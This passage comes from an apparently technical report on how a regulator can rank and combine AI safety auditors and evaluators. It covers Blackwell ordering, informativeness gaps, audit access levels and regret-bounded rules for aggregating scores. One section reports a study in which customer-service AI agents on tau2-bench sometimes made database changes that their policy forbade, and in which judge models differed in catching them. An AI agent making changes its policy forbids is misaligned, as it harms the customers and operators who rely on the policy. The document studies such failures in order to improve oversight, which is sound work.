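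With more than two states, even fewer pairs of tests can be ranked. Suppose a model can be harmless, moderately dangerous or severely dangerous. One test flags none of the harmless models, half of the moderate ones and all of the severe ones. Another flags 49%, 50% and 52% of the three grades respectively, and looks almost worthless. Yet the first test does not rank above the second, and Blackwell used a pair of this kind to show how demanding the order is. Say half of all models are moderately dangerous, a quarter fall in each other grade, and the regulator must decide whether to apply a safeguard that suits only moderate danger. The probability of moderate danger stays at 50% whatever the first test's result, but the second test's result changes it slightly.

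A regulator can use the reports from both A and C. Together they rank above either one alone, because the regulator can always ignore one of them. The later section on expert panels describes how to construct a combined evaluator that ranks above a given one. The next section gives a rule for when a regulator knows that one of two auditors ranks above the other but doesn't know which.

### By how much one auditor is better

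A yes-or-no ranking treats B's tiny advantage over C the same as C's large advantage over A. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) propose measuring the size of an advantage by the informativeness gap. The gap of A over B is the most that a decision maker could gain, on average, by using A's scores instead of B's. Larger stakes would inflate any gain, so they consider only decisions in which, for each action, the payoff under danger differs from the payoff under safety by at most one.

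For calibrated auditors the gap has a simple formula. Pick a threshold t, and let S(t) be the average amount by which an auditor's scores fall short of t, counting scores above t as zero. Then:

Gap of A over B = 2 × the largest value of S_A(t) − S_B(t) over all thresholds t

For A and C the largest difference occurs at a threshold of 5.5%. A clears 73% of the models, and its score for them is about 4.2 percentage points below this threshold, so S_A is about 0.030. S_C is zero, because none of C's scores is below 5.5%. A's gap over C is therefore about 0.061. The full set, for a prior of 10%, is:

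| | Gap over A | Gap over B | Gap over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| B | 0 | – | 0.003 |
| C | 0.037 | 0.069 | – |

A gap of zero is equivalent to a Blackwell ranking, so B's zero in the first column means A ranks above B. Neither B nor C ranks above the other, but C's possible advantage is more than twenty times B's, and most regulators would choose between them on that basis.

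The measure also covers auditors who are not calibrated, as long as the decision maker takes their scores at face value. Feng and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who nearly always forecasts 0% or 100%, and is then correct, but whose rare forecasts of 49% and 51% are each two points off. For every decision, this forecaster is at least as useful as a perfectly calibrated one who always forecasts 50%.

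Larger errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose A exaggerates and reports 60% after a flag, where the true risk is 33%, and missing a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one. The regulator restricts every model that scores above 50%, including the 1,800 safe models that A flags, and makes 1,900 mistakes in total. With B's calibrated scores, none of which reaches 50%, the regulator would have allowed every model and made 1,000 mistakes. B's gap over A rises from zero to 0.144, while A's gap over B stays at 0.092. A regulator who knew about the exaggeration could correct for it, since A's evidence is as good as before.

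Feng and colleagues show that anyone can estimate the gap from past predictions and their outcomes, without seeing how the predictors work. They tried this on AI forecasts of the weather and Bitcoin. A regulator of dangerous capabilities has few outcomes to use, so the gap is probably most useful for comparing auditors on test models whose dangers the regulator has planted or already knows.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) loosens Blackwell's order in a different way. Its decision maker has no prior but knows each test's error rates and sees its results over a whole population, and prepares for the worst mix of states that fits those results. One test then ranks above another if any two mixes that give the same results on the first also give the same results on the second. This keeps every ranking in Blackwell's order and adds rankings for some pairs that Blackwell's order leaves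 unranked.

When there are only two states, all of the auditors above tie. If the regulator sees that B flags 43% of models, and x is the share that is dangerous, then 0.7x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.43, so x is 10%. C's flag rate of 9.5% gives the same answer. With enough results, the regulator can use even a poor auditor's flag rate to work out exactly what share of models is dangerous, but not which ones. This order is therefore better suited to questions about many cases, such as what share of an AI agent's actions break a rule, than to a decision on one model.

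### What access does and does not guarantee

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries to the model and its outputs |
| Grey-box | The same, and some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs |
| White-box | The same, and the model's weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train it further |
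| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

The first three levels are nested. An auditor with white-box access can run every test that a black-box auditor can, and more. Further training, for example, may bring out a dangerous capability that queries alone would miss. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. They say this allows every evaluation technique that white-box access does, so a developer who fears theft could agree to it with little loss of evidence.

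Outside-the-box access does not fit into this sequence, because it does not by itself include permission to query the model. If one auditor has only read the developer's files and another has only queried the model, neither is in general better informed than the other. The files may describe dangerous training data that no query would reveal, and the queries may expose a failure that the developer never found.

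An auditor with all of another auditor's access and more does not necessarily rank higher, because Blackwell's theorem compares the evidence they collected rather than the evidence they could have collected. Suppose a white-box auditor spends the available weeks studying activations and never runs the black-box auditor's attacks. Adding noise to the white-box auditor's report then cannot reproduce the black-box auditor's report. Greater access implies a higher rank only if the auditor also has the other's evidence and makes full use of it.

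This may partly explain why Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access. They regard it as the minimum for an audit and acknowledge that it is not always enough. They argue that query results come unmistakably from the system itself, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Black-box audits are also cheaper and easier to standardise. Further access could only help an auditor with unlimited time, but one with a fixed budget has to give up some queries to read code. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test with two error rates. A regulator needs those rates to compare A, B and C, and cannot get them from a statement of access levels.

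When two auditors specialize in different risks, usually neither is better informed overall. A biologist may be better at judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a security expert may be better at judging cyberattacks. If each gives a single score for "dangerous", the biologist's score is more useful for some decisions and the security expert's for others. Separate scores for each risk would let the regulator rely on each auditor for the risks that auditor judges best.

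An evaluator with a stake in the result may give the least useful report even if it has the most evidence. A developer normally knows more about its model than any outsider, but the regulator receives only what the developer writes. For example, Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 about the speed of its research was a garbling of its private report, because anyone with the private text could have written it. Outside experts can also have a motive to reveal less than they know. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who compete for reputation. If both start with the same reputation, full disclosure is an equilibrium, but an expert who starts ahead may garble an evaluation to stay ahead.

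### Four evaluators with different information

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested what evaluators with different information make of the same evidence. The setting was tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. A written policy tells the agent when to refuse, for example when a customer wants to cancel a ticket that does not allow it. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, four sets of safeguards and three repetitions, which gave 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators passed or failed every episode:

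- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference answer.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the record of the agent's actions.
- The same judge also receives the policy document.
- A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task required a change, and left it alone otherwise.

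The judge without the policy agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. When the judge assessed an episode twice, its verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time, so a regulator would have learned almost nothing by asking it for a second opinion.

To find out which evaluators were right, Im and a colleague at the same organisation independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the records or leave them alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 episodes and settled the differences in a meeting. Policy compliance was the hardest to judge, and none of the four evaluators did better on it than a rule that always answers "compliant".

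Im also had stronger judges assess the 120 episodes. In 11, the agent had made a change the policy forbade, and 55 were fully correct.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 11 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 77% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 0 | 0 |
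| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 11 | 40 |

A judge with the policy document could always do at least as well as one without it, by ignoring the document. But the document made no real difference to GPT-4.1-mini, and it made the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol much too strict. With the policy, Sol passed no episode with a forbidden change in this sample, but it also failed most of the correct episodes, so a fail meant little. Without the policy, a fail was more informative and a pass less so. On these counts the two versions of Sol are unranked, like A and C, although one had strictly more information. The rates are rough because there were only 11 forbidden changes, but the increase from 11 to 40 wrongly failed episodes is too large to put down to chance.

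The boundary evaluator's perfect record on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no changes, which is what the evaluator's rule checks. When people judged more broadly whether the agent was right to change the records, they found 53 errors. The rule caught 24 of them, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the errors the rule missed were changes that the task required but that the agent made wrongly or at the wrong time.

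### What an auditor adds to evidence the regulator already has

All these comparisons assume that the regulator has no other evidence. A regulator who already has some should ask what each auditor would add to it, because a higher-ranked auditor may add less than a lower-ranked one.

Suppose the regulator has already run A's test on the 10,000 models and can now pay for one report. A report from A would only repeat the known result. B ranks below A, but if B's errors are unrelated to A's, B's report adds new evidence. Suppose also that each missed danger counts as a loss of 3 and each needless restriction as a loss of 1. With A's test alone, the regulator's best policy is to restrict every model that A flags, for a total loss of 2,100. With B's report as well, the regulator restricts only the models that both flag, and the total loss falls to 1,830.

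This reversal happens because the regulator's evidence overlaps with A's. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a ranking still holds after adding any evidence that is conditionally independent of both auditors' evidence. If the regulator's own test had been independent of A's and B's in this way, A would have remained at least as good a choice as B.

Related evidence can even make the lowest-ranked auditor the most valuable one. In the earlier example with two attacks, each auditor always reports 50%, so neither could rank lower, but a regulator who already has one auditor's finding becomes certain after learning the other's. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes the same structure but reports no instance of it in the joint human-AI decision tasks it examined. Duplicated evidence is probably the more common reason for a reversal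 in practice.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, proved that one auditor is the better choice, whatever else the regulator knows, exactly when a condition called "reveal-or-refine" holds. Every possible finding of the better auditor must either settle whether the model is dangerous or make it possible to deduce exactly what the other auditor found. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, explain the condition as a requirement that the better-informed auditor has seen everything the other has seen, unless it already knows whether the model is dangerous.

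Error rates cannot establish that auditor A has all the information auditor B has. Even if A's error rates are good enough for someone to imitate B's, A may not know which models B flagged. A white-box auditor meets the condition if it has also read the black-box auditor's full results. METR meets it relative to a reader of Anthropic's public August report, because METR had read both the public and private versions. A regulator choosing between two auditors should therefore ask whether either has the other's results, which the auditors can answer without revealing them.

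When one auditor ranks above another, it is always possible that the better one has seen everything the other has. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica) shows that this can fail in larger groups, where error rates may rank several pairs even though the better-informed auditors cannot all have seen everything that those ranked below them saw. A regulator with a large panel therefore cannot infer from the rankings how much the auditors' evidence overlaps. The panel's value also depends on how its members' findings relate, as well as on each member's quality. *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) holds the quality of two experts fixed and shows that varying only the relation between their findings changes how informative the pair is.

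The order in which a regulator consults auditors can matter too. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example by the statistician Eitan Greenshtein in which starting with the weaker test is better. In an audit version of the example, a model is safe with probability 80%. A strong test gives the right result three times in four and a weak test two times in three, with unrelated errors. The regulator will allow the model only if it is at least 91% likely to be safe, and the second test costs a small fee. If the first result is bad, no result of the second test could justify allowing the model, so the regulator stops. If the first result is good, the second test is worth its fee, and the regulator allows the model only if that result is also good. The final decision is the same in either order, but the strong test gives a good first result 65% of the time and the weak one 60%, so starting with the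 weak test saves some fees. Whitmeyer and Williams show that this cannot happen if the stronger source also satisfies reveal-or-refine, because whoever sees its result then already knows either the weaker one's result or the answer itself.

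## Combining two scores when nothing else is known

A regulator who meets two evaluators for the first time may have only their scores, with no error rates to compare and no prior. If the regulator assumes nothing about the evidence, no rule can guarantee regret below 1/4, which is what always answering 50% guarantees. Arieli and colleagues found two assumptions under which simple rules guarantee regret of about a tenth of that. In one, an evaluator has all the other's evidence and more, but the regulator does not know which evaluator has more. In the other, the evaluators' evidence is conditionally independent. In both cases, the evaluators are calibrated and start from the same prior, which the regulator does not know.

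### When one evaluator has seen everything the other has

If one evaluator had all of the other's evidence, a regulator who knew which one could adopt that evaluator's score, because it would already take the other's evidence into account. Arieli and colleagues call such evaluators Blackwell-ordered. Their definition is stricter than the order in the previous section, which doesn't require the better-informed evaluator to have the other's evidence.

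Averaging the two scores has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs when the prior is 50%, one evaluator has learned nothing, and the other has learned the truth. The scores are then either 50% and 0%, or 50% and 100%. The average is always 25 percentage points from the truth, and 0.25² is 0.0625.

Following whichever score is further from 50% has a regret of at least 0.0714, even though a confident evaluator has often seen more evidence. Suppose the prior is 50% and the less-informed evaluator reports 20% or 80%. When it reports 20%, the better-informed evaluator reports 0% with probability 5/7 and 70% with probability 2/7. When it reports 80%, the better-informed evaluator reports 100% or 30% with the same probabilities. If the scores are 20% and 70%, or 80% and 30%, the rule follows the less-informed evaluator and is 50 points away from the better-informed score. This happens with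 probability 2/7 and the squared gap is 0.25, so the regret is 2/7 × 0.25.

The best rule favours the more extreme score, but less strongly. Arieli and colleagues weight each score x by its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 4 for a score of 50% and rises towards infinity near 0% and 100%. When the scores differ by more than 40 percentage points, the weights are the square roots of the precisions. For scores of 5% and 30%, the precisions are 21.1 and 4.8, so the combined score is

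(21.1 × 5% + 4.8 × 30%) ÷ (21.1 + 4.8) = 9.6%

The plain average is 17.5%. The precision rule has a regret of 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee a lower regret when one evaluator has all the other's evidence. To prove this, Arieli and colleagues constructed a situation in which the regulator cannot tell which evaluator to believe. In it, the prior is 50%, x is a number below one half, and a coin toss decides which evaluator is better informed.

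| Less-informed evaluator's score | Better-informed evaluator's score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | (1 − 2x) / (2 − 2x) |
| x | 1 − x | x / (2 − 2x) |
| 1 − x | x | x / (2 − 2x) |
| 1 − x | 1 | (1 − 2x) / (2 − 2x) |

A score of 0 or 1 from a calibrated evaluator settles the matter. In the two middle rows, however, the regulator sees the scores x and 1 − x and has no clue which to trust. The best answer is one half, which is ½ − x away from the truth. The middle rows together have probability x/(1 − x), so every rule has an average loss of at least

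x/(1 − x) × (½ − x)²

The loss is largest where 4x² − 6x + 1 = 0, which gives x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 19.1%. The regulator then sees scores of 19.1% and 80.9% in 23.6% of cases, and the best possible answer in those cases is off by 30.9 percentage points. The loss is 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225 (exactly (5√5 − 11)/8).

The square roots come from the same kind of construction and are the best weights against an opponent who arranges the evidence as unfavourably as possible for a given pair of scores. Simulations showed that an opponent could exploit them when the scores were close together, so Arieli and colleagues switched to the full precisions for such scores. The switch makes the combined score jump. Scores of 5% and 45% combine to 11.4%, but 5% and 45.1% combine to 17.2%. A regulator would have trouble defending a decision that depended on that tenth of a percentage point.

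### When the evidence is conditionally independent

With conditionally independent evidence and a known prior p, Bayes' rule gives the benchmark exactly:

Combined score = (1 − p)x₁x₂ ÷ [(1 − p)x₁x₂ + p(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)]

This is the multiplication of odds from the first section, written in probabilities. The answer depends heavily on the prior. For scores of 5% and 30%, it is:

| Prior | Correct combined score |
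|---|---|
| 2% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 16.9% |
| 17.5% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 8.3% |

A higher prior lowers the combined score. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that, because the scores are fixed, a higher prior means the evidence behind them points less towards danger. If the prior is 2%, scores of 5% and 30% are both alarming, and together they are more alarming than either alone. With a prior of 20%, however, the 5% score is reassuring enough to outweigh the 30%.

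A regulator who does not know the prior has to guess it. Arieli and colleagues propose using the average of the two scores as the prior in Bayes' formula. For scores of 5% and 30%, the average is 17.5%, so the combined score is 9.6%. This average-prior rule has a regret of 0.0260. In its worst case, the prior is 12%, one evaluator knows only the prior and always reports 12%, and the other reports either 0% or 74.6%. When the second evaluator reports 74.6%, the correct answer is 74.6%, but the rule gives 34%.

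Regret is an average, so a small regret does not limit the error for the particular pair of scores a regulator receives. If the prior behind the 5% and 30% was really 2%, the rule's 9.6% is 43 points too low, but an error of that size cannot happen often. A calibrated evaluator's scores average out to the prior, so with a prior of 2%, one evaluator can report 5% at most 40% of the time, and the other can report 30% at most 6.7% of the time. The two scores then occur together in at most 3.8% of cases, and the error adds at most 0.007 to the average loss.

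No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225 here either. Suppose the prior is either 19.1% or 80.9%. If it is 19.1%, each evaluator reports 0% or 50%, and if it is 80.9%, each reports 50% or 100%. When both report 50%, the correct answer is 80.9% with the low prior and 19.1% with the high one. The regulator cannot tell which prior holds, so it can do no better than to answer 50%. The probabilities are the same as in the earlier construction, so the bound is also the same.

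### The same formula under both assumptions

For scores within 40 points of each other, the precision rule and the average-prior rule are the same formula. The precision rule is

[1/(1 − x₁) + 1/(1 − x₂)] ÷ [1/(x₁(1 − x₁)) + 1/(x₂(1 − x₂))]

Multiplying the top and bottom by x₁x₂(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) gives

x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) ÷ [x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂)]

For the average-prior rule, put (x₁ + x₂)/2 in place of p in Bayes' formula and double the top and bottom. The top is again x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂). The bottom is

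x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(x₁ + x₂)

This multiplies out to x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂², and the denominator of the precision rule simplifies to the same expression. A regulator with scores of 5% and 30% therefore gets 9.6% from either rule and does not have to decide which assumption holds.

If a guarantee holds for conditionally independent evidence whatever the prior is, it also holds when the evaluators share a test and have done separate work with unrelated errors. Among the cases in which the shared test gave one particular result, the evaluators' remaining evidence is conditionally independent, and the probability of danger given that result acts as their prior. The guarantee therefore holds within each such group of cases, and so on average over all of them.

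For these rules, not knowing the overlap is the same problem as not knowing the prior, so the average-prior rule's regret of 0.0260 applies to any amount of overlap of this kind. The evaluators may share anything from none of their evidence to all of it. This includes the case of the better-informed evaluator, where the other evaluator has only the shared evidence.

The guarantee does not cover separate tests with the same blind spot, because their errors are related even though the evaluators shared nothing. It also does not cover findings that mean something only in combination, like the two attacks in the first section.

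### Rules with a smaller regret

Arieli and colleagues reduced the regret for conditionally independent evidence slightly, to 0.0250, by adjusting the stand-in prior. They set it to 49% of the sum of the two scores, plus two percentage points if the sum exceeds 100%. They give no deeper reason for these numbers and call the variant non-intuitive.

Guo and colleagues search for the rule by computer, treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the information structure. In each round, the program gives more weight to the structures on which the current rule does badly, then finds the best rule for the new mixture. The average of the rules from all rounds has a regret of 0.0226, which leaves almost no room for improvement. This average rule is a table of answers for scores in steps of five percentage points, with interpolation in between, so a regulator could publish it but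 could not explain it with a formula.

They also tried limiting how fast the combined score may change, which would rule out jumps like the one from 11.4% to 17.2%. If the combined score can move at most four points for each point of change in one evaluator's score, the regret is about 0.024. The limit adds so little regret that a regulator could reasonably insist on one.

Chen and colleagues later found a formula that does as well as the computed table. It is a log-odds pool without a prior:

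log-odds of the combined score = 0.5168 × (log-odds of x₁ + log-odds of x₂)

Its regret is 0.022599. Full weight without a prior is right only when the prior is 50%, as in the first section. With any other prior, full weight counts the prior twice, because each score already contains it. A weight of about one half gives up some of the evidence to avoid this.

Applying these rules to the 10,000 models from the first section, with two tests whose errors are unrelated, shows where the rules do better than averaging the two scores and where they do not.

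| Result of the two tests | True share dangerous | Average | Average-prior rule | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the model | 62% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| One flags it | 5.3% | 16% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Neither flags it | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Mean squared shortfall | | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

All of the improvement comes from models on which the evaluators disagree. For models with two flags, the new rules are no better than the average, and the log-odds rule lowers the score slightly. Without the prior, a regulator cannot tell that 30% is a high score. The guarantee holds, but the rules can still understate the risk of models that both evaluators flag.

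### When the evidence reveals only a risk level

Even extensive evidence often cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, although the analysis so far has assumed that it can. Evaluators might be able to tell whether a model belongs to a high-risk class, with a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, or a low-risk class, with a 5% chance, but not whether the incident will happen. If two evaluators are both sure that the model is in the high-risk class, each reports 30%. The correct combined score is then also 30%, even if they worked separately, and multiplying their odds would be a mistake.

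Chen and colleagues studied this case for a regulator who knows neither the two risk levels nor how common each is. The evaluators' errors are unrelated once the level is fixed. The best weight for the log-odds rule rises to 0.585, and the regret is 0.0255. No rule can guarantee less than 0.0234, so the problem is harder than the original one. The other rules lose more:

| Rule | Score for 5% and 30% | Regret if evidence can settle the question | Regret if it reveals only a risk level |
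|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.5% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average-prior | 9.6% | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Average-prior, adjusted | 9.8% | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Log-odds, weight 0.5168 | 12.4% | 0.0226 | – |
| Log-odds, weight 0.585 | 9.8% | – | 0.0255 |

When one evaluator has all the other's evidence, the precision rule's regret stays at 0.0225, whether or not the evidence can settle the question. The benchmark is then the better-informed evaluator's score, so the risk levels behind it make no difference.

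### Evaluators who neglect the base rate

All these guarantees assume that evaluators combine their evidence with the prior correctly. People often give the prior, or base rate, too little weight. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, use the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 41%, but many people answer 80%.

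Kong and colleagues describe this error with a number λ between 0 and 1. An evaluator's score, in log-odds, is λ times the prior plus the evidence. A perfect reasoner has λ = 1, and someone who ignores the prior has λ = 0. The log-odds of two such scores add up to

2λ × prior + first evidence + second evidence

The correct total contains the prior exactly once, so at λ = ½ the sum needs no correction. Suppose two doctors each run a separate test of this kind, both tests are positive, and both doctors give the prior half its proper weight. Each reports 63%, which is far too high for one positive test. But multiplying their odds gives 74%, the right answer for two positive tests, and the patient can do this without knowing how common the disease is. If both doctors had reasoned perfectly, each would have reported 41%, and the patient could not have worked out the 74% from those two numbers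 alone.

Two evaluators who each underweight the prior to the right degree can be more useful together than two who reason perfectly, although a regulator with only one evaluator would want it to reason perfectly. In practice the regulator will not know λ, the weight the evaluators give the prior. Kong and colleagues propose a compromise that assumes λ is 0.7 and uses the average score in place of the prior. For any true λ, the regret of this compromise is within 0.013 of the best possible, whereas the regret of the average-prior rule can exceed the best possible by at least 0.051.

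They also tested the idea on people, using tens of thousands of different probability problems, with less encouraging results. About 57% of the answers fell outside the range between complete neglect of the prior and correct reasoning. Around 19% repeated the prior. Across all the answers, the plain average had the lowest average loss. The new rules did better only among answers that fitted the model. A sophisticated rule can therefore do worse than a plain average if the evaluators don't make the errors it allows for, and a regulator rarely knows which errors they make.

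A regulator could avoid the problem by asking evaluators to leave out the prior. Each would report how many times more likely its findings are if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. In the first section's example, this number is 3.9. The regulator would then supply one prior and count it once. It would still have to correct for any overlap in the evidence, but different priors, or different mistakes in using them, would no longer distort the scores.

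### What the prior or past scores would add

A regulator who knows the prior has no regret when the evaluators' evidence is conditionally independent and can settle the question, because Bayes' formula then gives the benchmark. The prior also helps under weaker conditions. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers evaluators whose evidence has diminishing returns, so that each evaluator adds less when there are already more of them. A regulator who knows the prior can then average the scores and multiply the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor, which gives a better guarantee than any rule that ignores the prior. With a prior of 10% and a factor of 1.5, for example, two scores of 30% become 40%.

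The average of a calibrated evaluator's past scores equals the prior, so the regulator can learn the prior even if nobody ever found out whether the models were dangerous. When one evaluator has all the other's evidence, the regulator can also tell which one to follow from the spread of the scores. Chen and colleagues point out that regret then falls to zero under either of the two original assumptions.

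This works less well when the evaluators share part of their evidence. The regulator then needs to use the probability of danger after the shared evidence in Bayes' formula, but an evaluator's average score gives only the probability before it. A regulator who uses the original prior instead counts the shared evidence twice.

Knowing the prior can even do harm if the evidence reveals only a risk level. Chen and colleagues found that Bayes' formula with the true prior then has a regret of 0.0403, much more than the 0.0255 of their log-odds rule, which uses no prior. The formula pushes agreeing scores past the higher risk level. A gentler version gives each score a weight of 0.656, subtracts only about half of the prior's log-odds, and has a regret of 0.0228. For scores of 5% and 30%, the two versions give:

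| Prior | Bayes' formula | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 20% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 14% |

The gentler version is probably safer for a regulator who roughly knows the prior but doubts that any test could settle the question. It is also less sensitive to an error in the prior.

A record of which scores occurred together can reveal still more. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example about rain, which works equally well for 300 AI models:

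| Models | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 100 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. The second evaluator scores only the first hundred models at 2/3, so two thirds of them must be dangerous. The first evaluator scores the first two hundred at 1/3, so a third of those must be dangerous. These two counts are equal, so the middle hundred must all be safe, although both evaluators gave each of them a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

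The average-prior rule gives these groups 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.056. That is more than twice the guaranteed 0.0260, because the evidence here does not satisfy the guarantee's assumption. A record of scores usually narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one, and Guo, Li and Mu then choose the decision with the best worst-case outcome. Their method needs many earlier pairs of scores and calibrated evaluators, and checking calibration requires known outcomes.

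### Why a larger panel makes the missing prior matter more

One might expect a regulator with many conditionally independent evaluators to need the prior less. Arieli and colleagues proved the opposite. With n equally good evaluators, the regret of every rule is at least

1/4 − 3√(log n / n)

As n grows, this approaches 1/4, the regret of ignoring everyone. The reason is that the same pattern of scores can mean danger under one prior and safety under another. Suppose every evaluator reports either 25% or 75%, and the prior is either 50% or 70%. With a very large panel, the regulator sees almost exactly these shares:

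| Prior | State of the model | Evaluators who report 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | safe | 25% |
| 50% | dangerous | 75% |
| 70% | safe | 75% |
| 70% | dangerous | 96% |

When three quarters of the panel report 75%, the model is almost certainly dangerous if the prior was 50% and almost certainly safe if the prior was 70%. A regulator who does not know the prior therefore learns almost nothing from these reports about whether the model is dangerous.

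In this example the regulator can still interpret shares of 25% and 96%. But adding a third possible prior, of about 74%, makes 96% ambiguous too, because a safe model would then also produce that share. Arieli and colleagues extend the chain by adding more priors and moving the scores closer to 50%, until the ambiguous patterns account for nearly all cases.

The formula doesn't constrain regret for panels of realistic size, because it is negative for fewer than about a thousand evaluators. Even with 10,000 it is only 0.16. Adding more evaluators of the same kind to the construction with two scores of 50% does give a bound for small panels. The regret of every rule is at least 0.0225 with two evaluators, 0.044 with three, and 0.09 with ten. With three, all of them may report 50% when the correct answer is about 90% or about 10%, depending on the prior.

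Regret rises in these figures because the full-evidence benchmark improves with every evaluator, and a regulator without the prior cannot match that improvement. This does not mean that extra evaluators make the regulator's decisions worse, since it can always ignore the third score. If the benchmark is instead the best single evaluator, a regulator with equally good evaluators loses nothing by following any one of them. The prior becomes more valuable as the panel grows. A regulator with money for a tenth evaluator might do better to spend it on finding out how often comparable models have turned out to be dangerous.

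### Very low scores and unequal mistakes

All the explicit rules above except the average share a weakness with the log-odds pool in the first section. If one score is 0%, the result is 0% unless the other score is 100%. This is correct if the evaluators are calibrated, but dangerous if one of them rounded down from 0.4% or was overconfident.

Scores near zero cause almost as much trouble. Suppose one evaluator reports 0.1% and the other 60%:

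| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average | 30% |
| Precision | 3.7% |
| Log-odds, weight 0.5168 | 3.4% |
| Average-prior | 0.35% |

The last three rules all have a regret of 0.026 or less under the assumptions for which their designers proposed them, yet their results here differ by a factor of ten. This difference has little effect on squared loss, because the square of the difference between 3.7% and 0.35% is only about 0.001. For a catastrophic danger, however, it could decide whether the regulator allows the model. A small regret is therefore weak evidence that a rule handles small probabilities well, and many risks that worry AI regulators have small probabilities.

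Like squared loss, the explicit rules above treat false alarms and missed dangers alike. Under the average-prior rule, scores of 5% and 30% combine to 9.6%, and scores of 95% and 70% combine to 90.4%, so a confident low score moves the combined score as much as an equally confident high one. Arieli and colleagues note that extending their results to other measures of loss is not straightforward. The next section considers decisions in which one of these mistakes is worse than the other.

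This even-handedness also makes the average-prior rule easier for a biased evaluator to manipulate. If the evaluator who reported 5% lowers the score to 1% to please the developer, the rule's result falls from 9.6% to 2.3%, while the plain average falls only from 17.5% to 15.5%. Arieli and colleagues assume that evaluators report honestly. A regulator who cannot rely on honest reports might set a minimum score. With a minimum of 1%, the scores of 0.1% and 60% would combine to 3.3% under the average-prior rule instead of 0.35%. If the model were safe, the higher figure would add only about 0.001 to the squared loss.

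## Combining evaluators of known quality when their overlap is unknown

A regulator can measure an evaluator's error rates by testing it on models whose dangers the regulator already knows. Testing evaluators separately shows how often each one flags dangerous and safe models, but not whether two evaluators make their mistakes on the same models. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the rule for combining evaluators' results that has the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning its average payoff under the least favourable correlation between those results. Chen and colleagues found that studying each evaluator separately does not lower the worst-case regret but can raise the guaranteed payoff considerably.

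### Two evaluators and one decision

The paper's main example is a Covid treatment that harms flu patients, with cough and fever as the evidence. The same numbers can describe a decision to block or allow an AI model. Suppose dangerous and safe models are equally common. Blocking a dangerous model has a value of 30, blocking a safe one has a value of −20, and allowing either has a value of 0. The first evaluator flags 90% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones. The second flags 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so it misses more dangerous models but raises fewer false alarms.

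A regulator who blocks whatever the first evaluator flags gets an average of ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per model. Following the second gives 6.5. Neither figure depends on how the evaluators' errors relate, but the payoff of a rule that uses both does:

| Block the model if | Least favourable correlation | Unrelated errors | Most favourable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first evaluator flags it | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
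| the second evaluator flags it | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
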